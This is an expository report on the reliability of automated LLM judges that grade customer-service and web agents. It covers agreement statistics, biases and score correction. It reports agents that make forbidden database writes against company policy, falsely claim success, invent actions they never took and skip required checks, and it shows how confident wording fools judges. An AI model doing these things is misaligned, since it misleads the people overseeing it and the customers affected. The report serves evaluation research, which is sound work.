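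OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) measures how often experts agree with each other and with an automated grader. It gives models tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief, and experts from each occupation compare pairs of finished products without knowing who made them. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and the grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. OpenAI does not consider the grader reliable enough to replace the experts.

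A grader can agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other, so a five-point gap between the two rates can understate how much less accurate the grader is. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, there are no ties, and the experts and the grader make mistakes independently. Two experts who are each right 82.4% of the time would agree in 0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 71% of cases. A perfect grader would agree with either of them 82.4% of the time. A grader that agrees with them only 66% of the time would be right in about 75% of cases, which makes it nearly eight points less accurate than an expert. If the experts disagree because both products have real merits, though, there is no single accuracy to estimate.

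The gap can be much wider. Caban cites a 2026 study of tool-using agents by Gurram, in which two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A single GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.567 against the human labels, and a panel of three models did worse, at 0.432. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians and clinical psychologists to choose the better of two written answers. The dietitians agreed with the judge 68% of the time and the psychologists 64%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

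Sometimes experts disagree too much for their ratings to serve as a standard for checking a judge. Caban describes a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of chatbot replies about mental health. Their Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means they agreed less than expected by chance. Caban concludes that the question was too loosely specified to measure reliably. That may be right, but alpha alone can't establish it, because careless labels, vague criteria and questions with several defensible answers can all lower agreement. These problems call for different remedies.

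### Careless labels

An annotator who skims a long trajectory will miss things. A second person can label the same run independently, and the two can then compare labels. If one of them changes their mind on seeing the relevant step, their original label was a mistake. Extra labels help correct random slips, but they don't help when every annotator is likely to miss the same error, such as a wrong value deep in a tool result.

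Another safeguard is to ask for evidence with each label. Caban had three language models answer questions about 55 research papers and quote the passage behind each answer. Between 8 and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper. An answer may still be right when its quotation is missing from the paper, but a developer can check those labels first. For agent runs, annotators could give the number of the step that decided their verdict.

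### Vague criteria, and criteria that change

Careful people will still disagree if the rubric doesn't define its terms. In Caban's exercise, the same four raters, the author and the three models, answered several questions about the same papers. Their alpha was 0.834 for which agreement statistic a paper reported, but 0.536 for whether the paper's use of statistics suited its design. The raters could find the statistic printed in the paper, but they had to interpret "suited". The share of papers judged to have a problem ranged from 61% to 84%, depending on the rater.

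Jia and colleagues faced a similar problem in deciding whether a judge's comments had caught an error that an expert had marked. Human reviewers credited the tool-calling judge with catching 96.9% of the relevant errors. When a second model graded the same judge prompt's output more strictly, the figure was 78.6%. Much of that 18-point difference presumably comes from different standards for what counts as catching an error.

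Repeating the judge will not expose this problem. Jia and colleagues' efficiency judge was the steadiest of the six, with an alpha of 0.934 across five repeated gradings, but it matched the human score on a three-level scale in only 35.6% of test trajectories. They suspect that it was marking agents down for errors unrelated to efficiency. (Its kappa with human scores was a respectable 0.76, so the result also depends heavily on how one measures agreement.)

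Developers can't always finalize a rubric before labelling starts. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nine practitioners grading model outputs. They needed criteria to grade, but they also worked out their criteria by grading, which the researchers called criteria drift. For example, someone might accept an agent's guesses at customers' addresses until the third wrong one, then treat any guess as a failure.

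When an expert's criteria drift during labeling, the calibration set ends up with labels from two different standards. Suppose an expert labels 200 runs and decides halfway through that guessing is a failure. If the expert had already passed 10 of the first 100 runs in which the agent guessed, a judge that follows the final rubric perfectly will agree with only 95% of the labels. Unless the expert relabels the early runs, the developer may "correct" the judge until it reproduces the abandoned standard.

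Jia and colleagues later automated part of the rewriting with a program that repeatedly revised a judge's rubric and kept versions whose scores varied less between repeated gradings. For the plan-quality judge, alpha rose from 0.628 to 0.814. More detailed scoring rules probably removed some real ambiguity. But the program selected only for consistency, so someone should check that the revised rubric still describes what the experts meant by a good plan.

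### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Experts who label carefully still disagree on some cases, even after discussing the rubric. For example, a shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a refund, and the customer writes "fine, whatever". One expert may accept this as confirmation and another may not, and each may admit that the other has a point.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* traces such disagreement to two sources. An instruction is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to tell what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. More context or a better definition may resolve the disagreement, but a rubric can't anticipate every case. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of checking judges is flawed in these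 cases because it makes each person choose one label. They propose asking both people and judges for every label that could reasonably apply.

A forced choice between verdicts can favor the wrong judge. In an invented example, experts and two judges grade 100 runs, first giving one verdict per run and then listing all defensible verdicts.

| Runs | Experts: one verdict / all defensible | Judge A: one / all | Judge B: one / all |
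|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clear successes | pass / pass | pass / pass | pass / pass |
| 15 obvious violations | fail / fail | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| 5 subtle violations | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / fail |
| 20 debatable runs | pass / either | pass / pass | fail / either |

On the full lists, judge B matches the experts on all 100 runs and judge A on 75. With one verdict per run, however, A agrees with the experts on 95 runs and B on 80, so a developer would choose A even though it misses a quarter of the real violations and doesn't recognize the debatable runs. B differs from the experts only in failing debatable runs that they pass. With B's lists, the developer can also decide how to handle those runs, for instance by reviewing them before a product launch but letting them through in routine monitoring.

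We cannot tell this from the experts' single verdicts, which would be the same if the 20 debatable runs were clear successes. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, unless raters are told how to choose when several labels fit, infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion are consistent with the same forced choices.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effects of choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. In one toxicity example with eight judges, Mistral Small best reproduced human decisions about which comments to filter, but ranked second worst on forced-choice agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced-choice agreement but was 30% worse at the filtering task. In the published version, which covers nine models, they report that choosing a judge this way caused a loss of up to 31%.

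These numbers are better evidence of what could happen than of how often it does. The human datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the fuller answers, varying how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. The tasks involved short texts, not agent runs. The problem should also be rare when the judge is checking a plain fact, such as whether a refund is in the database.

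The remedies take fairly little work, however. The simplest is to add a third option, such as "debatable", with a clear instruction on when to use it. A team that already has single verdicts can collect both a single verdict and a full list of reasonable verdicts for each item in a small subset, then estimate how people choose when they are unsure. In the simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as full data. If the team can't do that, comparing the judge with the spread of human verdicts is usually better than comparing it with the majority. Full lists require more work from annotators, and a lazy annotator could mark everything as debatable, so the team still needs to check for carelessness.

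Agreement is also weak on labels that look more objective. Annotators often disagree about whether τ²-bench agents followed policy, and software maintainers' decisions to accept or reject a code change are noisy too.

### What the labellers see

A careful label can still be wrong if the labeller lacks the evidence. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that must act on images, for example by reading figures from product photos and putting the right quantities in a shopping cart. To validate the judge, the researchers gave human annotators exactly the same information as the judge.

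Comparing the judge with annotators who see the same evidence is a good test of whether it applies the rubric as people would, because differences in evidence can't explain differences in verdicts. The comparison can't test whether that evidence is sufficient. For instance, an annotator reading the shortened transcripts that Im gave the judge would miss the same errors, and the two could agree perfectly.

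The risk is serious for this kind of agent. Ma and colleagues found that 53% of failures came from misreading an image in an otherwise correct series of steps, and such a run can look fine to anyone who doesn't check the image closely. Their partial safeguard is a separate program that compares the final state of the simulated device with the changes the task should have produced. If this program fails a run that the judge and annotators passed, either they had incomplete evidence or the program is too strict.

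Developers without such a program can label a sample of runs twice, first using only the judge's input and then with the original images, files and database as well. The labels that change show how much the judge's input leaves out. The second set is the one to use for judging whether the agent succeeded.

### When kappa falls to zero

Agreement statistics can mislead even when the labels are sound. Caban surveyed 55 papers and found that 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance. When nearly every run gets the same verdict, raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is, but kappa, which corrects for chance, becomes hard to interpret.

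Suppose experts fail 2 of 100 runs and the judge fails two different ones. They agree on 96 runs. With pass rates of 98% each, chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Moving just one of the judge's failures to a run the experts also failed would raise agreement to 98% and kappa to 0.49, so a judge that looked useless would have what a popular scale calls "moderate" agreement.

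Kappa also depends on the share of runs that succeed, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge that passes 95% of true successes and fails 90% of true failures has a kappa of 0.85 if half the runs succeed, but about 0.40 if 98% succeed. In the second case there are so few true failures that most of the judge's fail verdicts are wrong. This is a problem for anyone investigating the runs it failed, but it doesn't mean the judge has become worse at telling successes from failures.

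Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this difficulty in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*. They translated a benchmark for phone-style assistants into ten languages and tested their judge on translations of the same human-labelled trajectories. The share of successes should therefore be similar in every language, which makes the kappas easier to compare. On the runs that the judge decided, kappa ranged from 0.886 in Turkish to 0.971 in English and Mandarin.

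Fixed checks settle many runs before the judge's opinion counts. With each of the two models and two prompts that Caciolai and colleagues used, kappa was only 0.71 to 0.73 across all the English runs, but at least 0.93 on the runs that the judge decided. The fixed checks probably cause most of the remaining disagreement with people, so a better judge would hardly improve the overall figure. Lopsided verdicts do not explain the lower kappa here, but it is another reason to report which runs a kappa covers. A table of correct passes, correct fails, false passes and false fails makes both problems visible.

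### Does unreliability compound?

Judging is only one source of error, and Caban's multiplication rule implies that modest problems in the tasks, the simulated users and the judging together make a very poor test. Caban doesn't calculate a total for any benchmark, because the judging factor is an agreement statistic and three of the four benchmarks examined grade with fixed rules, so they have no second rater to compare. Comparing the rules' grades with experts' grades would supply the missing factor, and Lù and colleagues did this for WebArena's grader as a whole.

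The other inputs are also rough. Caban gives τ-bench's retail tasks a validity of 0.62, but that figure comes from the airline tasks, 38% of which an agent passed by doing nothing. The factor for simulated users, based on the gap between success rates with simulated users and with real people, is 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

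In a simple case, multiplying the scores of two stages gives the correct combined score only after correcting for chance. Suppose half of an agent's runs would succeed with real customers. The simulated customer changes the outcome in 20% of runs, and the judge misreads the simulated outcome in 25%, with both kinds of error equally frequent in each direction. If the errors are independent, the final verdict matches the real outcome in 65% of runs, which includes 60% with no error and 5% in which two errors cancel out. Multiplying the uncorrected scores, 0.8 and 0.75, gives only 60%. After correction for chance, the two stages score 0.6 and 0.5, and their product, 0.3, equals the corrected score for the final verdict.

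The product's weak point is its assumption that the judge's errors are independent of the simulated customer's. If the judge errs on every run that the simulated customer changed, the two errors cancel and the verdict is right in 95% of runs, a corrected score of 0.9. This could happen if the simulated customer tends to leave too early and the judge tends to pass unfinished work. If the two errors never fall on the same run, the verdict is right in only 55%, a corrected score of 0.1. Caban expects shared biases to make matters worse when models from one company write the tasks, play the customer and judge the result. They may well do so, but they could also make the verdicts more accurate, so the product is not a guaranteed upper limit. To find out how much validity remains, a team would have to compare final verdicts with the outcomes of matched tasks done for real users.

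## Which agent failures do judges pass?

A judge's overall agreement with human labels does not show which failures it passes, and some failures matter much more than others. In November 2026, Im applied four automatic graders to the same customer-service runs. A small judge passed about nine in ten of the failed runs, including every confirmed case where the agent changed a database against company policy.

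### A reservation that the agent should have left alone

In one of these runs, an airline customer wants to cancel a reservation. Company policy forbids the cancellation, so the agent should refuse, but it calls the cancellation tool anyway and the conversation ends politely.

The benchmark's own database check fails this run, but a GPT-4.1 mini judge that reads the conversation and the tool calls passes it. Im also used the same judge with the full policy document in its prompt, and a simple program, called the write check in this report. The write check compares whether the task called for any change to the database with whether the agent made one. In this run, the agent made a change when the task called for none, which Im calls a premature commitment and this report calls a forbidden write.

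The full experiment covers 2,160 runs on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents. Two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict. They answered three questions about each run:

- **Task:** did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse an illegitimate one?
- **Policy:** did the agent comply with the company's rules?
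- **Commitment:** did the agent make a change when one was needed and hold back when it was not?

The answers can differ. For example, an agent that gets the customer's confirmation but then changes the wrong item has complied with the policy but failed on the other two.

### Nine in ten failures passed

As mentioned earlier, the judge agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of the runs. The published counts show where the two differed:

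| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database check passes | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Database check fails | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

The judge passed 96% of all runs, although only 53% passed the database check. Almost all the disagreements are the 929 runs that the judge passed and the database check failed. Cohen's kappa between the two graders is only about 0.07.

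Since the database check makes mistakes too, the human labels are better evidence. Im weighted the 120 labelled runs to represent the full set and reports a false-pass figure of 0.399 for the judge on the task question. This is a share of all runs, not of failed runs, so it makes the judge look better than it was. A rule that passes every run would match the human task labels 56.8% of the time, which means that 56.8% of runs truly succeeded. It follows that

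share of runs that truly failed = 1 − 0.568 = 0.432

share of failed runs that the judge passed = 0.399 / 0.432 ≈ 92%

The judge's specificity was therefore only about 8%. It wrongly failed about 3% of successful runs (0.018 / 0.568), but this rate is bound to be low for a judge that fails almost no runs.

Annotators confirmed 11 forbidden writes in the sample, and the judge passed all 11. It also passed many runs in which the agent should have changed something and didn't. In one retail run, a safeguard blocked a legitimate change to an order, and the judge passed the polite conversation that followed.

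### Adding the policy, the full transcript and a stronger model

Missing information was not the main reason the judge failed. The judge originally did not have the policy, and Im had shortened long transcripts, which affected 57 of the 120 labelled runs. But the small judge still passed all 11 forbidden writes when given the policy, 10 when given the full transcript without the policy, and all 11 when given both.

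Im then tried two stronger models on the full transcripts. The first two columns of the table are calculated as above, and the last two are counts. A run is fully correct if it has a "yes" on all three questions.

| Grader | Failed runs passed | Successful runs failed | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89% | 2% | 10 | 1 |
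| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 89% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 79% | 8% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0% | 74% | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 50% | 3% | 0 | 2 |
| Database check | 16% | 20% | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, was clearly better than the others but still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. With the policy, it passed none, but it also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. Testing it only on known violations would not reveal those 40 errors.

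Im concludes that the policy made Sol stricter but no better at telling successful runs from failed ones. The table supports this on the task question. Without the policy, Sol passed 77% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones, a gap of 47 points. With the policy, the gap was 26 points.

Some of those 40 rejections may have been justified, though. The annotators first disagreed a lot about policy compliance, so they agreed to judge it by the state at the end of the conversation and to forgive missteps the agent had corrected. Sol may have rejected some runs because the agent broke a rule along the way. Checking this would require labeling the 40 runs for procedure as well as the final result.

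### What a one-bit check can do

The write check needs no model. It fails every run in which the agent makes a change that is not among the benchmark's expected changes, and it caught all 11 confirmed forbidden writes. It could not have missed any of them, because Im counted a run as a confirmed forbidden write only if it contained such a change and the annotators called the decision wrong.

Annotators found 53 runs with a wrong commitment decision, and the write check caught 24 of them. It caught the 11 forbidden writes and 13 runs in which the agent failed to make a required change. In 25 of the 29 runs it missed, a change was required and the agent made one, but it was the wrong change or came at the wrong time. For example, an agent that refunds the wrong order passes the write check. The check also wrongly failed 6 of the 67 runs with a correct commitment decision.

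Even so, no judge matched the human labels on task or commitment significantly better than the write check did. The samples are too small to show that Sol and the write check are equally good, and the two make different errors.

The write check also requires someone to specify in advance whether a change is appropriate. Im suggests that a company could do this for each type of request, but that may not be enough for cases like the cancelled reservation, because the airline allows some cancellations and forbids others, depending on details such as when the customer booked. A useful check would have to look up those details, so someone would have to turn part of the policy into code.

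The benchmark also contains errors, so the expected answers used in the write check and the database check are not fully reliable. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* reports that the maintainers revised 29 of 50 airline tasks for the benchmark's next version, τ³-bench.

### How much weight the 11 cases can bear

The two annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company. They disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 runs and settled these cases in a meeting. Before the meeting, their agreement (kappa) was 0.686 on task, 0.477 on commitment and 0.306 on policy, even though they had already rewritten the policy criterion. No grader matched the policy labels better than a rule that marks every run compliant. These labels therefore can't support a ranking of graders on policy.

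The main finding held when Im kept only the labels on which the annotators had agreed independently, before the meeting. The small judge passed all 10 of the forbidden writes that remained.

With only 11 cases, Sol's 6 passes give a 95% Wilson interval of about 28% to 79%. Im also chose the sample partly by how the graders disagreed, so the unweighted counts don't estimate how often judges would pass forbidden writes in general. All the judges came from OpenAI, and only Sol was a recent model. The finding that the small judge passed about 92% of failures is much firmer, because the rate was almost the same in the 1,007 runs that failed the database check and in the human-labelled sample.

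Forbidden writes occurred in 58 of 300 airline runs without safeguards, but in only 2 of 240 retail runs, where fewer tasks call for a refusal. Im tried to prevent them by having a model check each change before the agent made it, but found no significant reduction. In one retail run, this checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was pending. The software had cut the tool result at 800 characters, and the order's status was at character 950.

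### Violations behind a correct result

Unlike a forbidden write, a skipped check or a missing confirmation may leave no trace in the database, in which case the database check also passes the run.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz et al., 2026) describes a customer who says they booked a flight that morning and wants to cancel it. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels the flight without looking up the booking date. The result is correct if the customer is telling the truth, but the agent would also have cancelled the flight for a customer who lied.

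The researchers looked for such cases in a corrected version of the τ²-bench airline tasks. They used a model to turn the policy into code that checks the conditions for each change. They then replayed each run and searched for an earlier tool call that had given the agent the facts it needed. They counted a near miss if there was no such call and the final database was correct.

Six agents each ran 200 times. Of the runs in which an agent changed the database, 8% to 17% were near misses, depending on the agent. These percentages depend on design choices. The check that agents skipped most often was looking up a flight's status. The researchers added the tool for this check because the benchmark lacked one, although agents could also get the information from a flight search. The detector matched one author's labels perfectly on about 400 runs, but a version whose code came from another model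 had a precision of only 35% to 41%.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a similar method but counts individual changes in runs that passed. For a standard agent, 25.4% of the changes in airline runs, 47.6% in retail runs and none in telecom runs lacked a required lookup. The airline and retail rates differ from the earlier 8 to 17% partly because they are shares of changes rather than runs, and the generated policy code may explain more of the difference.

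*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses a wider definition of a violation. It counts a success as corrupt if the agent broke a rule, misstated the policy, made up data, claimed an action it had not taken, ignored the customer's stated preferences or left a question unanswered. By this standard, 27–78% of three agents' successes on τ-bench were corrupt. When corrupt successes were excluded, the share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24%.

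But the grader that found these violations was itself an automated judge, GPT-5, with the policy and the correct answers in its prompt. A similar setup led Sol to mark 73% of the fully correct runs in Im's sample as failures. Cao and colleagues analyzed 131 cases by hand and found both real violations and faults in the benchmark. Their upper figure of 78% could still include many false alarms. Having people label a sample of apparently clean runs would help show how many.

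A judge that sees only what the agent saw cannot detect some violations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests cases in which the user approves an action but a fact elsewhere in the organization's records makes it a violation. Human reviewers found that five models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. The deciding fact is missing from the agent's context and therefore from the transcript, so a judge can't catch the violation by reading the transcript more carefully.

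### Why a confident ending looks like success

A judge usually reads an account of the run and does not inspect the result. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that on τ-bench a successful run and a failed one can end in the same polite hand-off, because some tasks require no change. The judge in that paper, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, made the opposite error from Im's judge, calling 640 of 660 runs failures, including all 64 successes. Its accuracy was still 87% because nine in ten of the runs had failed.

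AUROC measures how well a judge separates failed runs from successful ones, regardless of how strict the judge is. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. The Mistral judge scored 0.483, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Advani tested five judges on τ²-bench runs, comparing true successes with failures in which the agent claimed to have finished. The highest score for any combination of judge and prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. Giving judges the full task specification, which the agents did not have, did not raise the highest score.

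Advani attributes the weakness to confident closing language. Three judges rated failed runs with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" as more complete than failed runs in which the agent admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect judge would have rated both groups equally. In a small follow-up test, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20 to 25% of cases.

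This effect is large but can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640 and made almost no difference for Llama 3.3. The rest of the conversation may be just as reassuring, or the judges may not have worked out which changes the task required.

A second experiment in the paper, on a benchmark of tasks in personal apps called AppWorld, is weaker evidence than it seems. Advani reports a best AUROC of 0.54, but the experiment compared agents that falsely reported success with agents that correctly reported failure. All of these agents had failed their tasks, so a judge that recognized every failure with equal confidence would score 0.5.

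Agents differ greatly in how often they falsely claim success when they fail. On τ²-bench, such claims accompanied 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. If judges are more lenient toward failures with these claims, they will overrate Qwen3-Max-Thinking more than GPT-5.2. An agent's output may also mislead a grader in other ways. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that published a status update and then reported that it was still a draft.

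Advani also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were wrong, and its AUROC fell from about 0.83 on new tasks to below 0.70 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. It had learned the wording of failures in one domain, so it is better suited to choosing which runs people should read than to scoring an agent.

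Judges do much better when the text contains the evidence that decides the question. *AgentVidBench* (2026) had judges score how agents worked through questions about videos, without giving the judges the correct answers. Three judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, separated correct from incorrect runs with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. These judges are newer models and the task is very different, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models, but the results show that the 0.65 ceiling does not apply to judges in general.

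### Asking the judge to check each step

A judge may also miss a fault because it was not told to look for it. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this by inserting single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model.

When the judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, it flagged 45% of the faults that left the refund or escalation correct. Most of that 45%, which Im cites as the rate at which judges detect such faults, reflects the judge's tendency to flag certain kinds of request even when the run was correct. The faults were more common in those kinds of request. When Mohammadi compared each faulty run with the correct run it came from, the judge flagged the faulty version only 4.8 percentage points more often.

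The same model did far better when it was shown every step and told to check each one, and both changes mattered. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of 100 correct runs. When it was shown every step but told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates for faulty and correct runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

This seems to contradict Im's finding that giving a small judge the full transcript and the policy hardly helped. But the support desk has a short procedure with a fixed order, so a missing step is easy to spot. An airline policy has many conditions that depend on the fare, the date and the customer, and the agent may perform every usual step and still reach the wrong decision.

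The step-by-step judge also caught a much smaller share of the faults that Mohammadi had not inserted. An agent handled 60 requests on its own and failed 13, and the judge caught only 6. In the other 7, the agent stopped after looking up the order and wrote a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the request. The judge also failed to check the reply against the steps. In one run, the agent followed the procedure but then told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, which appeared nowhere in the record. The judge passed the run with 92% confidence.

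### Position, length and family

Research on judges that compare two chatbot answers has identified other biases. The best known are that judges favor answers in a particular position, longer answers, and text from their own model family. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured position and length effects in 21 judges, using a standard set of answer pairs.

Position bias was measured by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. A judge that chose the first answer 69% of the time would score 0.19. Scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, compared with 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference in length between the two answers had almost no effect on the verdict, with a correlation of at most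 about 0.01 for every judge.

These results come from one prompt, short texts and models with their reasoning switched off. They also apply only partly to agent runs. This kind of position bias arises only when a developer asks a judge to compare two runs, not when it grades one at a time. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that judges comparing runs may overlook wrong arguments in tool calls and may prefer the longer run even when the extra steps add nothing. A small length effect on chatbot answers does not rule out that preference, since a long run can look like thorough work.

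Norman and colleagues did not measure whether judges favor agents from their own model family. Im cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues that found models favoring their own text. The agents and judges in Im's experiment all came from OpenAI, which may have made the judges more lenient. This is unlikely to be the main cause of their leniency, because Advani's judges came from four companies and were also poor at spotting failures by agents from several other companies.

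### The same wrong answer every time

A judge can make these errors consistently. Of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias. On a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers, its agreement with those answers was only 0.289, measured by kappa.

Im's judge repeated its verdict on 98.2% of runs, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two graders that each passed 96% of runs at random would agree about 92% of the time.

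Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps only if its errors vary from one verdict to the next. Mohammadi took three verdicts per run from the step-by-step judge, which tripled the cost and brought no measurable improvement. The majority verdict missed 42 of the invented promises in agents' replies, and all three verdicts missed 32 of those.

A judge that gives consistent verdicts on one day may still give different ones later. Two months after the first tests, Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model on a newer version of the software that serves it. The judge repeated its original verdict on only 289 of the 400 runs. The output format had also changed, but this did not affect the judge's decisions.

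## How can a score be corrected for the judge's known errors?

A judge that makes errors can still give an accurate success rate if developers know how often it makes each kind of error. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied this correction to automated judges. It needs the judge's raw pass rate on the runs of interest, plus estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set.

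### From the raw pass rate to the true rate

The raw pass rate combines correct passes and false passes. The judge passes a share of the failures equal to 1 − specificity, so

raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

raw rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

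and solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it passes 60% of an agent's runs. The true success rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. As a check, if 50 of 100 runs succeeded, the judge would pass 45 of the successes and 15 of the failures, or 60 runs in total.

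If a new version of the agent gets a raw rate of 66%, its true rate is 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%. The agent has improved by 10 points, but its raw rate has risen by only 6. A judge whose error rates stay the same multiplies every true difference between agents by the denominator, here 0.6.

The size and direction of the error depend on the agent's true success rate. This judge's false passes and false fails cancel out at 75%, so it overstates rates below that and understates rates above it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that even a judge with 90% agreement with the reference labels can report a rate up to 10 points too high or too low.

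### When the denominator is close to zero

Statisticians call the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, Youden's J. It equals the share of successes that the judge passes minus the share of failures that it passes. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes everything. The score from a judge that passes everything can't be corrected, because it would be 100% whatever the agent did.

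The correction becomes unreliable well before J reaches zero. A judge that passes 97% of successes and 92% of failures, roughly like the small judge in Im's experiment, has a J of 0.05. If half of an agent's runs succeed, the raw rate is 94.5%, and the formula correctly returns 50%. But if the calibration set puts the specificity at 10% instead of 8%, the corrected rate becomes 64%. At 6% it becomes 17%, and at 5% it is negative. With 50 labelled failures, the standard error of the specificity is almost 4 points, so all of these estimates would be unsurprising.

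*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example of this with real data. One of the judges, Mistral Large, graded a small model's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. The judge's J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, and the interval for the corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. Readers can at least see from such a wide interval that the corrected score is unreliable, which they could not tell from the score alone. Fiedler recommends publishing the sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval, next to any corrected score.

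### How many runs to label

The corrected rate is uncertain because the test covers a limited number of runs, and also because the error rates themselves are estimates. Lee and colleagues combine both in one variance formula. With n judged runs, m₀ labelled failures and m₁ labelled successes, it is approximately

variance = [raw (1 − raw) / n + (1 − true)² × spec (1 − spec) / m₀ + true² × sens (1 − sens) / m₁] / J²

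The table applies it to the judge from the first example, with 1,000 judged runs, a raw rate of 60% and equal numbers of labelled successes and failures.

| | 50 labelled runs | 500 labelled runs |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the judged runs | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| Contribution of the specificity estimate | 0.00210 | 0.00021 |
| Contribution of the sensitivity estimate | 0.00090 | 0.00009 |
| Sum, divided by J² (0.36) | 0.0090 | 0.0015 |
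| 95% interval for the true rate | 31% to 69% | 42% to 58% |

With 50 labels, almost all the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Judging a million more runs would narrow the interval by less than a percentage point on each side. A developer who ignored the judge's errors would report 60% with an interval of 57% to 63%, which looks precise but excludes the true rate of 50%.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each error-rate estimate. This widens the first interval slightly, to between 30% and 70%. It also prevents an estimated error rate of zero when a judge makes no errors on a dozen runs.

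Each of the judge's error rates is estimated from only some of the labels, and there may be few of those. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 48 of 50 answers by web agents, with a kappa of 0.83. Only seven of the answers were correct, and the judge passed six of them. Its sensitivity is therefore 86%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 49% to 97%.

The number of labels needed depends on the agent's true success rate, so a general rule about label counts may not apply. Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points when the judge recognizes 90% of successes and 70% of failures. But their example has a raw rate of 30%, which is what this judge would give an agent that never succeeds. Even at that rate, their published code gives a width of about 13 points with 200 labels if half of them are successes.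 At a true rate of 50%, the variance formula gives a requirement of about 640 labels for a 10-point interval, however many runs the judge grades.

### Which runs to label

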